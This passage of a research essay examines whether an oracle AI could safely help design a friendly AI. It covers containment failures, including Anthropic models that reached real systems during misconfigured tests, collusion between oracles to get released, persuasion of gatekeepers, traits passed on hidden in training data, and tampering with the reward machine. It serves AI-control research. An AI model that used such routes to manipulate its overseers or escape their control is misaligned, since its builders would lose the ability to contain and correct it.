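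Isolation can also fail through ordinary mistakes. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. Each model was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment left it online. Axios reported in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) that the first three cases resulted from a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner.

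The models did not have to defeat a barrier to get online because there was none. The earliest case dated from January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August, after its first search of about 141,000 test records had missed a set of records from tests with internet access. The company believes none of the four cases would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. The models were agents carrying out hacking exercises, not oracles, but an oracle's builders also need to test its isolation repeatedly from outside, rather than infer it from the plan or from what they told the machine.

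In Armstrong's example of throttling, the oracle can answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined", so it would take much longer to talk anyone into anything. He notes that richer answers each carry more risk but reduce the need for follow-up questions. By the arithmetic above, a single 10-bit probability can carry no more information than ten yes-or-no answers. Even an oracle with three possible answers can steer people through the plain content of its answers, for example by favouring one line of research over another.

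Resetting the oracle after each question wipes its working memory, so it can't carry a plan from one question to the next. Armstrong ranks this as more useful than limiting what the oracle is told. But the people asking the questions keep the old answers, build on them and quote them in later questions, so the oracle may still learn a good deal about what it said before. Resetting also makes the oracle less useful. On a long design project, its owners would have to describe the state of the project again each time, and the more they include, the less the reset achieves.

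A time limit can restrict how long the machine may compute, like the five seconds in Bostrom's sketch, or how far ahead the oracle's goal extends, like the one-week deadline for the perfect battery. An external switch can enforce the first kind, but a fast enough machine may do a great deal of thinking in five seconds. The second kind has to be part of the goal, so a switch can't enforce it. Armstrong points out that a rule about time works only if the machine understands time as its makers do, and an oracle that can redefine its own clock can redefine the rule. Neither limit restricts what happens after people read the answer. In the battery story, people built the factory after the blueprint had arrived on schedule.

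Armstrong expects that withholding knowledge about people from an oracle would do little to prevent manipulation. Every question contains information about the people asking it, including their language, their concerns, what they already know and what they think is possible. A machine that infers much more from data than people can will learn more from a question than they realise they revealed, and they will not notice the mistake. Questions about friendly AI are especially revealing, since nobody can ask how to serve human interests without saying a lot about humans.

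Some evidence also suggests that persuasion requires little knowledge of the reader. Argyle and colleagues (2025) tested several kinds of AI persuasion on political issues and found no evidence that tailoring a message to the reader or letting the reader interact with the AI worked much better than sending everybody the same message. An oracle with no information about its reader might still be persuasive.

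Armstrong nevertheless thinks these restrictions are worth having. One of his reasons is that people with opposed politics could agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately, but could not agree on the goals of an AI that acts in the world. That argument supports building an oracle first, but the agreement ends when somebody asks the oracle to design a friendly AI, because people must then decide whose values to include.

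### The low-bandwidth oracle

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) turned throttling into a specific design. It assumes, as a worst case, that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that it gets its highest possible reward by escaping, and that at least one of its possible outputs would eventually lead somebody to release it. An oracle free to output anything will find and produce that output. The paper therefore proposes either a counterfactual oracle, which receives a reward only when nobody reads its answer, or a low-bandwidth oracle, which can only choose from a short list of answers that people have judged safe beforehand.

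The list is the main safeguard because the oracle, however intelligent, can't escape by using an output that isn't on it. People can write out the allowed answers one by one, or estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow everything shorter. The second method lets the oracle answer more kinds of question, but nobody knows how to estimate that length with confidence, and even one word might be dangerous in some circumstances.

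The other safeguard is to reward the oracle only for its current answer, and not for anything that happens in later episodes. Otherwise it might give a series of answers that are each harmless alone but together bring about its release. In this design, the reset therefore shapes the oracle's incentives as well as limiting its memory.

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate the reward with a list of companies. The implicit question is which company's shares will do best over the next week. People read the answer, act on it if they like, and look at the results when the week is over. If the oracle's choice came r-th out of N companies, it receives

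R = (N − r) / (N − 1).

The best company earns a score of 1 and the worst earns 0. The oracle only has to work out which answer will earn the highest score, so people don't have to put the question into words and can use the oracle for aims they recognise when they see them but can't define. That would be attractive for work on friendliness. But it also means the oracle aims at whatever people will approve of by the end of the episode, which may differ from what is good for them.

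People always see this oracle's answer, so naming a company may persuade investors to buy its shares. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not the oracle replies, a property they call "top answer preserving". The forecast may raise the share price of a company that would have come first anyway, but this doesn't change the best answer. The worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely result likely just by naming it.

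One of their examples comes close to the friendly-AI proposal. People list research projects and ask the oracle which is most likely to succeed. They can fund its choice along with another project picked at random, for comparison, and reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turns out. Their judgement of this may be entirely subjective.

For friendly AI, the list might hold 32 research directions that people have already thought of. A good answer could save years of work, but the oracle could only choose from the list, even if all 32 directions were hopeless. The episode would also have to last until someone could judge the research, which might take years, and a longer episode gives the answer more time to affect the judges.

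People might try to get a longer answer by using more than one oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine that people trust messages of up to 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. The people ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. Each oracle chooses from 32 safe answers, but together they choose from 32 × 32 = 1,024 combinations, which nobody has approved. If one combination would get both oracles released, each has a reason to supply its half. They can do this without communicating, as long as each can predict what the other will do.

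The arrangement is safe if people can check the first half by itself, because they can then run the first oracle, reward it and shut it down before starting the second. If they can judge the first half only after seeing the second, the rewards depend on the combination and the oracles can collude. The design therefore suits questions that divide into small parts people can verify one at a time.

A design for a friendly AI does not obviously divide into small pieces that can be checked separately. Delivering 200,000 bits in 5-bit pieces would take 40,000 questions, with a check after each. This approach might suit some of the work, such as choosing which of several known proof methods to try next, because a failed attempt shows up quickly. But nobody knows how to judge a fragment of a goal system before the rest exists, and a fault in a goal often lies in how the parts combine.

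### How far words can move people

A full design would require long text, which gives an oracle far more opportunity to manipulate its readers. For many years the best-known evidence about such manipulation came from role play. Yudkowsky played an AI in a box, and other people played gatekeepers who would earn $10 if they kept it there. Armstrong reports that three of the five gatekeepers let the "AI" out after nothing but argument. The games show only that some people can be persuaded to do this, because there were just five games, the stakes were small, and Yudkowsky kept the transcripts private.

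*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) provides better evidence. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations took a median of 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

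The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Relative to the comparison group, the debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, ordinary members of the public by 4.7 and the AI systems by about 14. No individual human did better on average than the AI systems.

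Hackenburg and colleagues then limited the AI to human reply length and speed. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. With these limits, its advantage over debaters who had trained against it disappeared. The number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and across all groups the number of claims predicted persuasion very well.

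This is only partly encouraging for oracles, because the throttled AI still moved people by nearly 10 points, about as much as the trained debaters did. About six 55-word replies total roughly 350 words, or up to 14,000 bits, which is thousands of times more than a choice from a list. The experiment compared long text with short text and did not test single-bit answers.

There is also conflicting evidence on length. *Just the Facts* (2026) studied conversations in which an AI argued people out of conspiracy beliefs. Telling the AI to be brief cut its output from 1,226 to 588 words per conversation and the number of claims by about a third, without detectably reducing the effect. The two results are compatible if persuasion weakens only below a few hundred words, but this is a guess, because the topics also differed.

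*Just the Facts* also found that an AI free to give facts and counterarguments changed beliefs about as much when it wasn't told to persuade as when it was, so an oracle with honest aims could also shift its users' beliefs. Warning people that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably protect them. The effect clearly weakened only when the AI had to argue without evidence or reasons, and an oracle with that restriction would be of little use for explaining a design.

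Readers were also poor at spotting falsehoods. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, whether people felt a persuader had made things up had almost no relation to the share of its claims that were false. False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones. Specialists reviewing a technical design should do better than these participants, who were members of the public discussing politics. But an oracle is worth consulting on friendly AI because it knows more than those specialists, so they might still miss its false claims.

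In the voice conversations studied in *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), every version of the AI shifted people's opinions compared with a control group, by at most about one point on a scale from −5 to 5. Audio is therefore no safer than text when it comes to persuasion, and it adds tone of voice.

Another study suggests that the effects are smaller in ordinary life. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The hidden persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the open conversation moved it by 21.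 Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into such a conversation.

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Karthik Tadepalli, 2026) makes a broader version of this argument. Campaigns and intelligence agencies everywhere can now use AI systems that beat expert persuaders in experiments, but Tadepalli finds no evidence of corresponding effects in the real world.

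People who consult an oracle about friendly AI, however, resemble the group that had the open conversation. They asked the question, want the answer and will study it closely for weeks. The reassuring result depends on the subject seldom coming up and on users being busy with something else, and neither is true of an oracle project.

The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. This helps only if the decision comes months after the answer, so a compulsory delay between reading a design and building it would be a simple precaution. In the last of the four experiments, participants could immediately give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence over the comparison group, while professional fundraisers raised it by about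 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation, but the charity had already received the first one.

All these figures are averages over many people and one kind of topic. A manipulative oracle may need to win over only one person with access to the controls, and an average is little help in predicting whether it could. Requiring several people to agree before anyone acts on an answer would at least make manipulation harder.

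### When another machine reads the answer

A project to build a friendly AI might also use the oracle's output as training examples for another AI, and reviewers might approve the examples after finding nothing objectionable in them. Experiments on subliminal learning suggest that such a review can miss problems.

Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered the effect, and Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe how it works and test its limits. The researchers tell one language model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers and separators, then train another model, the student, on the remaining sequences. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes says "cat", though it has never seen the instruction about cats and no training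 example mentions an animal.

A person checking the data would have seen only numbers. The trait seems to survive in small statistical preferences for some digits over others. As the student learns to reproduce these preferences, other behaviour that its network happens to link with them also changes. Nobody told the teacher to hide a message, so the leak was unintentional.

The leak is fragile, however. Nief and colleagues found that it depends on LoRA, a training method that saves compute by leaving the original network unchanged and training a small set of added numbers. The effect is weak if that set is very small or very large, and it disappears when the whole network is trained. It also depends on context. In one test, training raised the share of a student's answers that mentioned wolves from 9% to 50%, but the share was 13% when the standard opening instruction was removed. Some models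 showed no effect.

Nief and colleagues call this an unstable channel for passing on behaviour, and their evidence suggests it is unlikely to ruin a friendly AI by accident. They tested only small models whose inner workings are public. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in larger OpenAI models, but OpenAI does not publish the details of its training service, so outsiders can't tell whether the same explanation applies. Accidental leaks also don't show how much a capable system could pass on deliberately. The cautious policy is to count training data as part of the output channel, at its full size in bits, even if the data looks unremarkable.

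### Choosing a format

A project can change formats as it goes. It could start with a fixed list, to learn which research direction looks best, and move to text only for questions that people can't reduce to a list. It could also accept long answers only as formal proofs, and run them through a proof checker before anyone reads them. The sizes below are upper limits for one answer, and they add up over repeated questions.

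| Format | Size | What it can add to a friendly AI design | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One yes-or-no answer | 1 bit | An opinion on whether a human design has a particular flaw | People rely on an answer they can't verify |
| One choice from 32 approved answers | 5 bits | A pick from designs or research projects that people have already written down | Every option may be bad; safe answers may combine into a dangerous one |
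| A probability to three figures | 10 bits | An estimate of how likely a design is to fail a given test | A falsely low estimate gets a bad design approved |
| One page of text | Up to 20,000 bits | A new idea, the outline of a proof, or an explanation of a flaw | Persuasion, including by false claims that readers don't recognise |
| A 300-page design with code | Up to 6 million bits | The whole design | People build something they don't understand |
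| An uncompressed image, 1,024 by 1,024 pixels | 25 million bits | A diagram, which a drawing program could make from a short text | Data that no viewer can see |
| A minute of CD-quality mono audio | 42 million bits | A spoken explanation of about 150 words | Persuasion by voice, and data that no listener can hear |

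## Rewarding answers so that influencing the reader does not pay

Even an oracle with no flaw in its containment may gain by influencing its readers. If its builders score it on events that happen after people have read its forecasts, it can score higher, as any predictor could, by making those forecasts come true. It can do this without being hostile to people.

The sociologist Robert Merton named this phenomenon the "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) recounts that he used the term for a false belief that makes people behave in ways that bring it about, and illustrated it with a bank run. Depositors who think a sound bank is failing withdraw their money, which makes it fail.

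### Why a good scoring formula is not enough

The standard way to reward a forecaster is a proper scoring rule, a formula under which the best expected score comes from reporting one's true estimate. Take the quadratic score. If a forecaster announces probability p for an event whose true probability is q, the expected score is

2[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] − p² − (1 − p)².

For any fixed q, this is highest when p = q. The guarantee fails if announcing p changes q.

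Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money, and the true chance of a run becomes

q = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are self-consistent, meaning that each is exactly right once people have read it. Under the quadratic score, 10% and 90% each have an expected score of 0.82, while 60% has only 0.52 because the outcome is less certain. The highest expected score, 0.89, comes from announcing that a run is certain, which makes the true chance 94.6%. An AI that maximized only its score would therefore publish that forecast, which is slightly false and very bad for the bank.

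Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations with exactly one self-consistent forecast in which some other forecast scores better. In their simulations of 948 random cases with five possible outcomes each, the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the probabilities that resulted from it averaged 0.10. For yes-or-no questions, a specially built rule can make this error arbitrarily small, but it must penalize mistakes enormously more at some probabilities than at others. They proved that no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for questions with three outcomes.

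The direction of this incentive is also worrying, because proper scoring rules give higher scores, on average, when the outcome is easier to predict. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) points out that this rewards a forecaster for making the world more predictable, and that dead people are much more predictable than living ones.

### Steering without a plan

The AI in the bank example predicts the effect of its own forecast. Forecasts can also gradually become more self-fulfilling when no part of the system predicts their effects.

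Machine learning researchers study this as performative prediction, a term Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, traces the word to "performative utterances", sentences that do something instead of describing it. Researchers look for training methods that produce models that do well on the data that results from their use. One method is to publish a forecast, see what happens, retrain on the result as if it were a fixed fact, and repeat.

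Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, such retraining settles on a self-consistent forecast. They think this could be safer than maximising the score directly, because the starting point, rather than the system, determines which forecast it settles on. In the bank example, a first forecast of 50% falls to 10%, while one of 70% rises to 90%. In the second case a bank run is likely, even though nobody aimed for one.

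*The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (Demski, October 2019) presents the problem as an informal story about a prediction machine. In an everyday version that came out of discussion of the story, a person asks the machine what they are going to do and treats some of its predictions as suggestions. The machine learns from the results and repeats the predictions that worked best as suggestions, so the person's behaviour becomes more regular. Together, the machine and the person search for predictions that come true, although neither is trying to.

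In a recent experiment, a forecaster became more accurate without changing how it made predictions. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) had 201 people play five rounds of a game with two boxes. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an "AI" had predicted that the player would take only box B, and nothing if it had predicted that the player would take both. The "AI" was a fixed rule that predicted "only B" every time for some players and "both" every time for the others. Its overall accuracy still rose from 50.7% to 59.2%.

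The improvement in accuracy came from the players whose predicted choice was always "both". They kept finding box B empty, and more of them began taking both boxes. Naito and Shirado describe this as consistent with a self-fulfilling prophecy, but the prediction also set the prizes, so the players may simply have learned which choice won them more. Either explanation would be a problem for the builders of an oracle, because a reward for accuracy would have increased without the oracle learning anything.

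Builders also can't rely on a good record among existing users. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies cases in which both an app's existing users and its potential users react to its predictions. In the worst case, the existing users make the predictions look right while the wider population does the opposite. Rodemann and colleagues prove a trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it.

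### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke propose rewarding the oracle only when nobody reads its answer. People ask for the value of some measurable quantity F, such as a company's profit next quarter, and the oracle gives an answer, o. A random draw then decides whether anyone reads it. The oracle must be unable to influence or foresee the draw.

Usually the oracle gets a reward of zero, its episode ends, and a switch shuts it down. Only then do people read the answer. Occasionally the draw produces an erasure event, E, and nobody ever sees the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits until the true value of F is known, and rewards the oracle for accuracy. In symbols, the reward is

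R = I_E × S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise, and S is a proper scoring rule. A common choice is S(F, o) = −(F − o)², the squared error with a minus sign.

To find the best answer, let ε be the probability of an erasure. Let m be the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer, and v the variance of F in that case. The oracle's expected reward is

−ε × [(m − o)² + v].

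Since nobody reads o when there is an erasure, neither m nor v depends on o. The oracle therefore can't increase its reward by making the world more predictable (lowering v). It can only move o closer to m, so its best answer is o = m, the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. If people did read the answers that earn rewards, both m and v would depend on o, and the oracle could increase its reward by influencing readers.

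The same reasoning applies to a message that would persuade its readers to release the oracle. If people read the message, the episode has already ended with a reward of zero, and if the message is erased, it persuades nobody. Unlike the low-bandwidth oracle, this design needs no limit on the length of the answer, and people can ask many questions in one episode by adding up the scores.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the arithmetic on 26 fictional companies. Their oracle, a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, received a company's identity and had to predict its profit. If nobody read the forecasts, profits ran from 25 for the first company down to 0 for the last. If people read a company's forecast, its profit became 0.7 times that figure plus 0.6 times the forecast.

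Consider the company that would earn 6 if the forecast went unread. The counterfactual oracle learns to answer 6. When people read that answer, the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8, so the forecast is too low by 1.8. An oracle scored on answers that people read would instead be drawn to the number that stays true after publication:

o = 4.2 + 0.6o, which gives o = 10.5.

Repeated retraining on published results would move the forecast from 6 to 7.8, then to 8.88 and 9.53, and eventually toward 10.5. The final forecast is perfectly accurate, but 4.5 of the 10.5 comes from its own influence.

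Armstrong and O'Rourke plotted two error curves against the number of erased episodes, the only ones the oracle learns from. The average squared error fell to zero in erased episodes but not in those where people read the answer, because the oracle was predicting what would happen if nobody read it. The profit formula implies that this second error should level off at about 19 if people ask about all the companies equally often, since a forecast of x is off by 0.3x when people read it. The experiment confirms that the oracle learns the intended answer from this reward. It provides little evidence about safety with a capable oracle, because a network this small could not have planned to manipulate anyone.

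### A correct answer about the wrong world

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that people who ask a question intend to read the answer, so an answer that assumes they won't read it describes a situation they are not in. In the company example above, the oracle tells the investors 6, but they get 7.8.

Asking for a self-consistent answer avoids this error but brings back the problem that there may be several such answers. Heitzig traces the difficulty to a debate among economists and philosophers about whether anyone can predict social events in public. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, proved that a correct public prediction can exist even when people react to it. Their proofs did not settle which prediction to announce when several would be correct. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*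 (2025), an earlier paper from Bengio's group, warned that even a purely predictive AI might in effect choose among them.

In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will see the answer. Forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each be accurate if announced, and with no forecast the chance is 40%. By picking one, the oracle would decide something about her future that she never asked it to decide. Heitzig proposes that it report a range instead, calculated by a rule fixed in advance. Under some simplifying conditions, the range lies between the chance without a forecast and the self-consistent value that repeated asking would reach from there, so here it is 10% to 40%. A more even-handed rule includes every self-consistent value, but the resulting range of 10% to 90% gives the founder very little information.

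Bengio and colleagues have ordinary program code, outside the predictor, choose the answer. If several answers are self-consistent, the code chooses among them by written criteria that people can audit. If none is, it can choose the one with the smallest mismatch.

The objection is serious for forecasts of profits or elections. It matters less for technical questions, because a proof stays valid after people read it, and whether an AI design would be friendly if built depends very little on who has read the design. Scoring the answers is a more serious problem with using a counterfactual oracle for such questions.

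### The same idea as ordinary training

*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Wei Dai, 2019) describes the design in machine-learning terms. An erasure means that the current question becomes a training example. The system compares the oracle's answer with a correct answer, or label, that the oracle's output did not influence. Training never stops, so the oracle can adjust as the world changes.

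The random selection happens after the oracle has answered. Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, an essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, explains that this helps because any question might turn out to be a training example. If the oracle can't predict which questions will be selected, it can't behave well in training and differently in use. This improves on ordinary testing, which a capable model may recognise.

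The guarantee holds only on average, however. Suppose one question in a hundred leads to an erasure, and the oracle has a hidden flaw that makes it give a single disastrous answer. There is a 99% chance that people will read that answer before training can correct the flaw. The design removes the reward for such an answer, but it doesn't stop the oracle from giving it for another reason.

One of several remaining problems Wei Dai listed is that training may not produce a model that aims at what its builders reward. Dai at first thought that a simple automatic comparison with an independent label would rule out cheating, but changed position after an objection from the researcher Alex Turner. A physical machine computes the score, and a model might learn to aim for a good score in that machine instead of a small error in its answers. The two aims produce the same behaviour until the model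 finds a way to tamper with the machine.

Even a model whose goal is to make its answer match the truth might try to change the truth to fit its answer, if it found a way out of its box. The builders need a model that reduces its error while treating the truth as something it can't affect. Wei Dai called this a rather unnatural kind of agent. It closely resembles the consequence-blind oracle that Rubi and Johannes described, and nobody knows how to ensure that training produces one.

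### Keeping the reward inside one episode

Like the low-bandwidth oracle, the counterfactual oracle is safe only if its goals don't extend beyond the current episode. In the comments on *Oracle paper*, the post in which Armstrong announced the design, a reader imagined an oracle that answers every question with the message most likely to get it released. Eventually somebody would read the message, and the oracle would get its maximum reward. Armstrong replied that the builders define the reward and can limit it to a single episode. Another reader asked whether this just assumed that the AI would cooperate.

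Whether training favors models that influence future events depends partly on the training method. Commenters on Wei Dai's post considered a method that leaves a model alone after each success and scrambles it completely after each failure. Each update depends only on the current episode, but over a long run the models that survive are those that arrange their own future successes. Gradient descent gives no such advantage to a model that sacrifices accuracy now for an easier question later. Hudson notes that commercial competition can still favor influence, because customers who keep whichever forecaster has the best record also select for forecasters that influence events.

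In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) use a physical barrier to enforce the boundary. Their agent, BoMAI, works in a sealed room with a human operator and chooses actions to maximise only the current episode's reward. Opening the door ends the episode. BoMAI could persuade the operator to carry out a plan in the outside world, but its rewards would be final before the plan could begin, so power outside the room would not increase them.

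This works only if BoMAI understands that events outside the room can't change its reward. Otherwise, it would have a reason to influence them. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter argue that BoMAI's model of the world becomes accurate with experience, so it eventually loses any such ambition, hence the word "asymptotically" in the title. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later version, makes the same argument. Neither version of the design protects the operator, because within the episode BoMAI gains from anything that makes the operator give it a high reward, including flattery or a convincing falsehood.

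Hudson instead sets two forecasters against each other. Suppose people must choose between two plans, the first with a 50% chance of success and the second with a 25% chance. They ask only one forecaster about both, follow the plan with the better forecast, and score the forecaster by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result. Honest forecasts have an expected score of −0.69. If the forecaster falsely gives the first plan a 20% chance, people choose the second, whose failure is easier to predict, and the expected score rises to −0.56.

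With two forecasters, people can reward each one with its own score minus the other's. An easier question then raises both scores equally, so it changes neither reward. Hudson proves that, if both forecasters know the true probabilities, people can find and follow the better plan. In toy experiments, this kind of training also removed manipulative behaviour that a model had already learned. But people can score the forecasts only after someone carries out one of the plans. If the plans are two designs for a powerful AI, someone would have to build one of them first.

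### Repeated questions and other oracles

Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that asking a question again after its answer is erased, though a natural reaction, defeats the design. The first oracle gets its reward when nobody reads its answer, but people may well read the second oracle's answer to the same question. If the first oracle expects this, it predicts a world that an oracle has influenced.

In the example of the 26 companies, suppose people keep asking oracles until they get an answer, and all the oracles reason alike. A forecast then always reaches the public. For the company that would earn 6, the only consistent answer is 10.5, the self-fulfilling forecast that the erasures were supposed to prevent.

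One reader of *Oracle paper* suggested telling the oracle to assume that all future answers will also go unread. Armstrong replied that the oracle would then describe a very strange world. If the chance of an erasure is one in a hundred, the chance of three in a row is one in a million, and people who kept getting no answer would probably behave oddly. He preferred to make erasures rarer and forbid asking again. Rarer erasures slow the oracle's learning, because with one erasure per thousand questions, it needs about a million questions to get a thousand scored answers.

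A ban on asking again also requires the project to leave an important question unanswered, perhaps for years. Predicting a world where nobody reads the answer becomes less useful as people come to depend on oracles. If governments and companies plan around the answers, an oracle asked about the economy may correctly predict the disruption that follows when no answer comes.

Separate projects can unintentionally spoil each other's training. If two firms run counterfactual oracles with independent random draws, each oracle learns from cases in which the other's forecast was public, so both can end up predicting markets that oracles are moving. The firms could fix this by sharing a single draw, so that all the oracles' answers are erased together, but competitors would have to agree to it.

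Two capable oracles with related questions might also coordinate on purpose. When one oracle's answer is erased, people usually still read the other's, which could make the outcome the first was asked about easier to predict. Each oracle would give up a little accuracy in exchange for this help from the other. They could do this without communicating, as could two low-bandwidth oracles that each supply half of a dangerous message.

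A commenter on *Oracle paper* described a stranger version, in which an oracle treats its own choice as evidence about similar oracles that ran before it. If it chooses a message that would help free oracles in general, they probably did too, and one of them may already be free and about to release this one before its shutdown. Resetting the oracle's memory does not prevent this, because the reasoning requires no memory. *Oracle AI* lists two posts from late 2019 in which Armstrong discussed the problem. The second is about having oracles reject all such deals.

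### Why "design a friendly AI" has no score

The counterfactual reward needs a quantity F that will become known even if nobody reads the answer. For example, accountants will publish a company's profit whatever the oracle predicts. No such number exists for a newly invented AI design, so after an erasure, an automatic system would have to grade a document that no person has seen.

It could build the design and observe the result, but the result would then depend on the answer, so the step in the derivation that showed steering was useless would no longer hold. A machine that builds whatever the oracle describes also gives the oracle a much more direct way to affect the world than a human reader does.

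Human judges would have to read the design, and the oracle would gain by impressing them. Sealing the judges in a room like BoMAI's would keep the oracle from benefiting from anything outside, but it would still get the highest reward for the design that looks best to them. A program could grade the design without anyone reading it, but only if somebody had already written down what makes an AI friendly, which is most of the problem the oracle was supposed to solve.

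Armstrong and O'Rourke give a medical example of a question that can work. People can ask whether a treatment will succeed, provided that they really test the treatment after an erasure. The treatment exists before the oracle answers, and the test doesn't depend on the answer. People could likewise ask whether an AI design of their own will pass a particular safe test. The score would measure only whether the oracle predicted the result correctly, not whether passing makes the design friendly.

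People could also reword the request as a forecast, for example of what researchers will eventually write about friendliness if they get no help from the oracle. The automatic system could then compare the answer with what the researchers write, but that text may take years to arrive. Wei Dai pointed out that an oracle might expect a hostile AI or an unfriendly government to control its reward by then. The oracle would then give its present users whatever answer it expected those in control to enter as correct, because that answer would score best.

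## Choosing what to ask

Nobody can score an answer to "design a friendly AI" without already knowing what makes an AI friendly. Yudkowsky raised a more basic objection in *Dreams of Friendliness*. Suppose someone asks an oracle, "What is the code of an AI that always does the right thing?" To answer correctly, the oracle must already know what "right" means in every situation the new AI might face, so its builders must have already solved the problem they wanted it to solve. Yudkowsky called such an oracle FAI-complete, by analogy with "AI-complete", a label for tasks that only a machine with full human intelligence could do.

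Yudkowsky added that an oracle with this knowledge would hardly need people to question it, because it would know what they ought to ask, and its owners might as well let it act. A reader wondered whether making the first friendly AI an oracle would still be a sensible precaution, perhaps adding two bits of safety to the fifty that the theory provides. Yudkowsky thought such a machine should be called a "Friendly Oracle AI", because its builders would still have done all the theory and proofs.

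### Knowing what people want and aiming at it

A superhuman oracle could probably learn what people mean by "right" from human writing, as is often argued, just as it learns chemistry. But it could understand what people want without acting on it, as a confidence trickster does with a victim. The builders have to make the system's answers depend on its knowledge of human wishes, and they have to do this in the first version, before the system understands much.

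Designers can't solve this by telling an early version of the AI to follow their true meaning once it is clever enough to work it out. Its program or training has to include a criterion for what counts as their true meaning, and the designers have to supply that criterion with an imperfect understanding of their own values. If they get it slightly wrong, a more intelligent system will be better at satisfying the wrong criterion. It may even correctly predict that they would object, yet have no reason to act differently.

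Armstrong replied to objections of this sort that a safe oracle requires much less than a friendly AI does, because the instruction to stay in the box and answer accurately is short and even political opponents could agree on it. One critic answered that "obey my commands" is just as short and easy to agree on. Armstrong said that this defines a genie but not a safe one, which would have to follow the intention behind a command and extend it sensibly to unusual cases.

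Another critic thought that using an oracle only moves the difficulty to choosing the questions. For example, a manufacturer asks how to make paperclips, and the oracle displays the design of a machine that would turn everything into paperclips. If the manufacturer then asks for a method that a decent person would be willing to use, the oracle displays the design of a similar machine that looks harmless.

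Armstrong's reply works for a question like "At what temperature does this compound boil?", where accuracy doesn't depend on anyone's values and the oracle needs only skill and honesty. It doesn't work for Yudkowsky's question, because "accurate" has no clear meaning there until somebody decides whose idea of right counts and what to do where people disagree. Either the person asking decides, and has to write the specification, or the oracle decides, and people have to trust its choice. FAI-completeness therefore rules out handing over the whole problem in one sentence, but not asking whether a proof contains an error.

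### Smaller requests

A smaller request is safest if it is narrow, checkable and reversible. A narrow request concerns one technical matter, so the oracle has little need to model how people think. People can test the answer to a checkable request without trusting the oracle, and they can undo the results of a reversible one if the answer is wrong. "Design a friendly AI" is none of these, because it covers everything people value, nobody has a reliable test for the answer, and a powerful AI with faulty goals might stop people from switching it off.

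In January 2012 the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre where Bostrom and Armstrong worked, asked LessWrong readers for suggestions in *Safe questions to ask an Oracle?*. One reader proposed starting with questions whose answers people already know, so that the oracle can't tell a test of its honesty from a real request. Another wanted every answer to come with evidence, including a machine-checkable proof for answers about friendliness.

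Someone else suggested adding a limit to the question, such as using no more than 100 kilowatt-hours of energy. Others explained why this limit is hard to define. Energy spreads outward from any action without disappearing, so a strict count would eventually include much of what happens afterwards. A looser count has loopholes. For example, the oracle might use its 100 kilowatt-hours to create a second machine, which would do the work on its own energy and bring back the answer.

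The most critical reply was that no question is safe by itself, because the risk also depends on the oracle's design, goals and knowledge, how people confine it, and what they do with the answer. For example, a request for a protein sequence may be harmless if a chemist examines the result on paper, but disastrous if an automated laboratory makes the protein.

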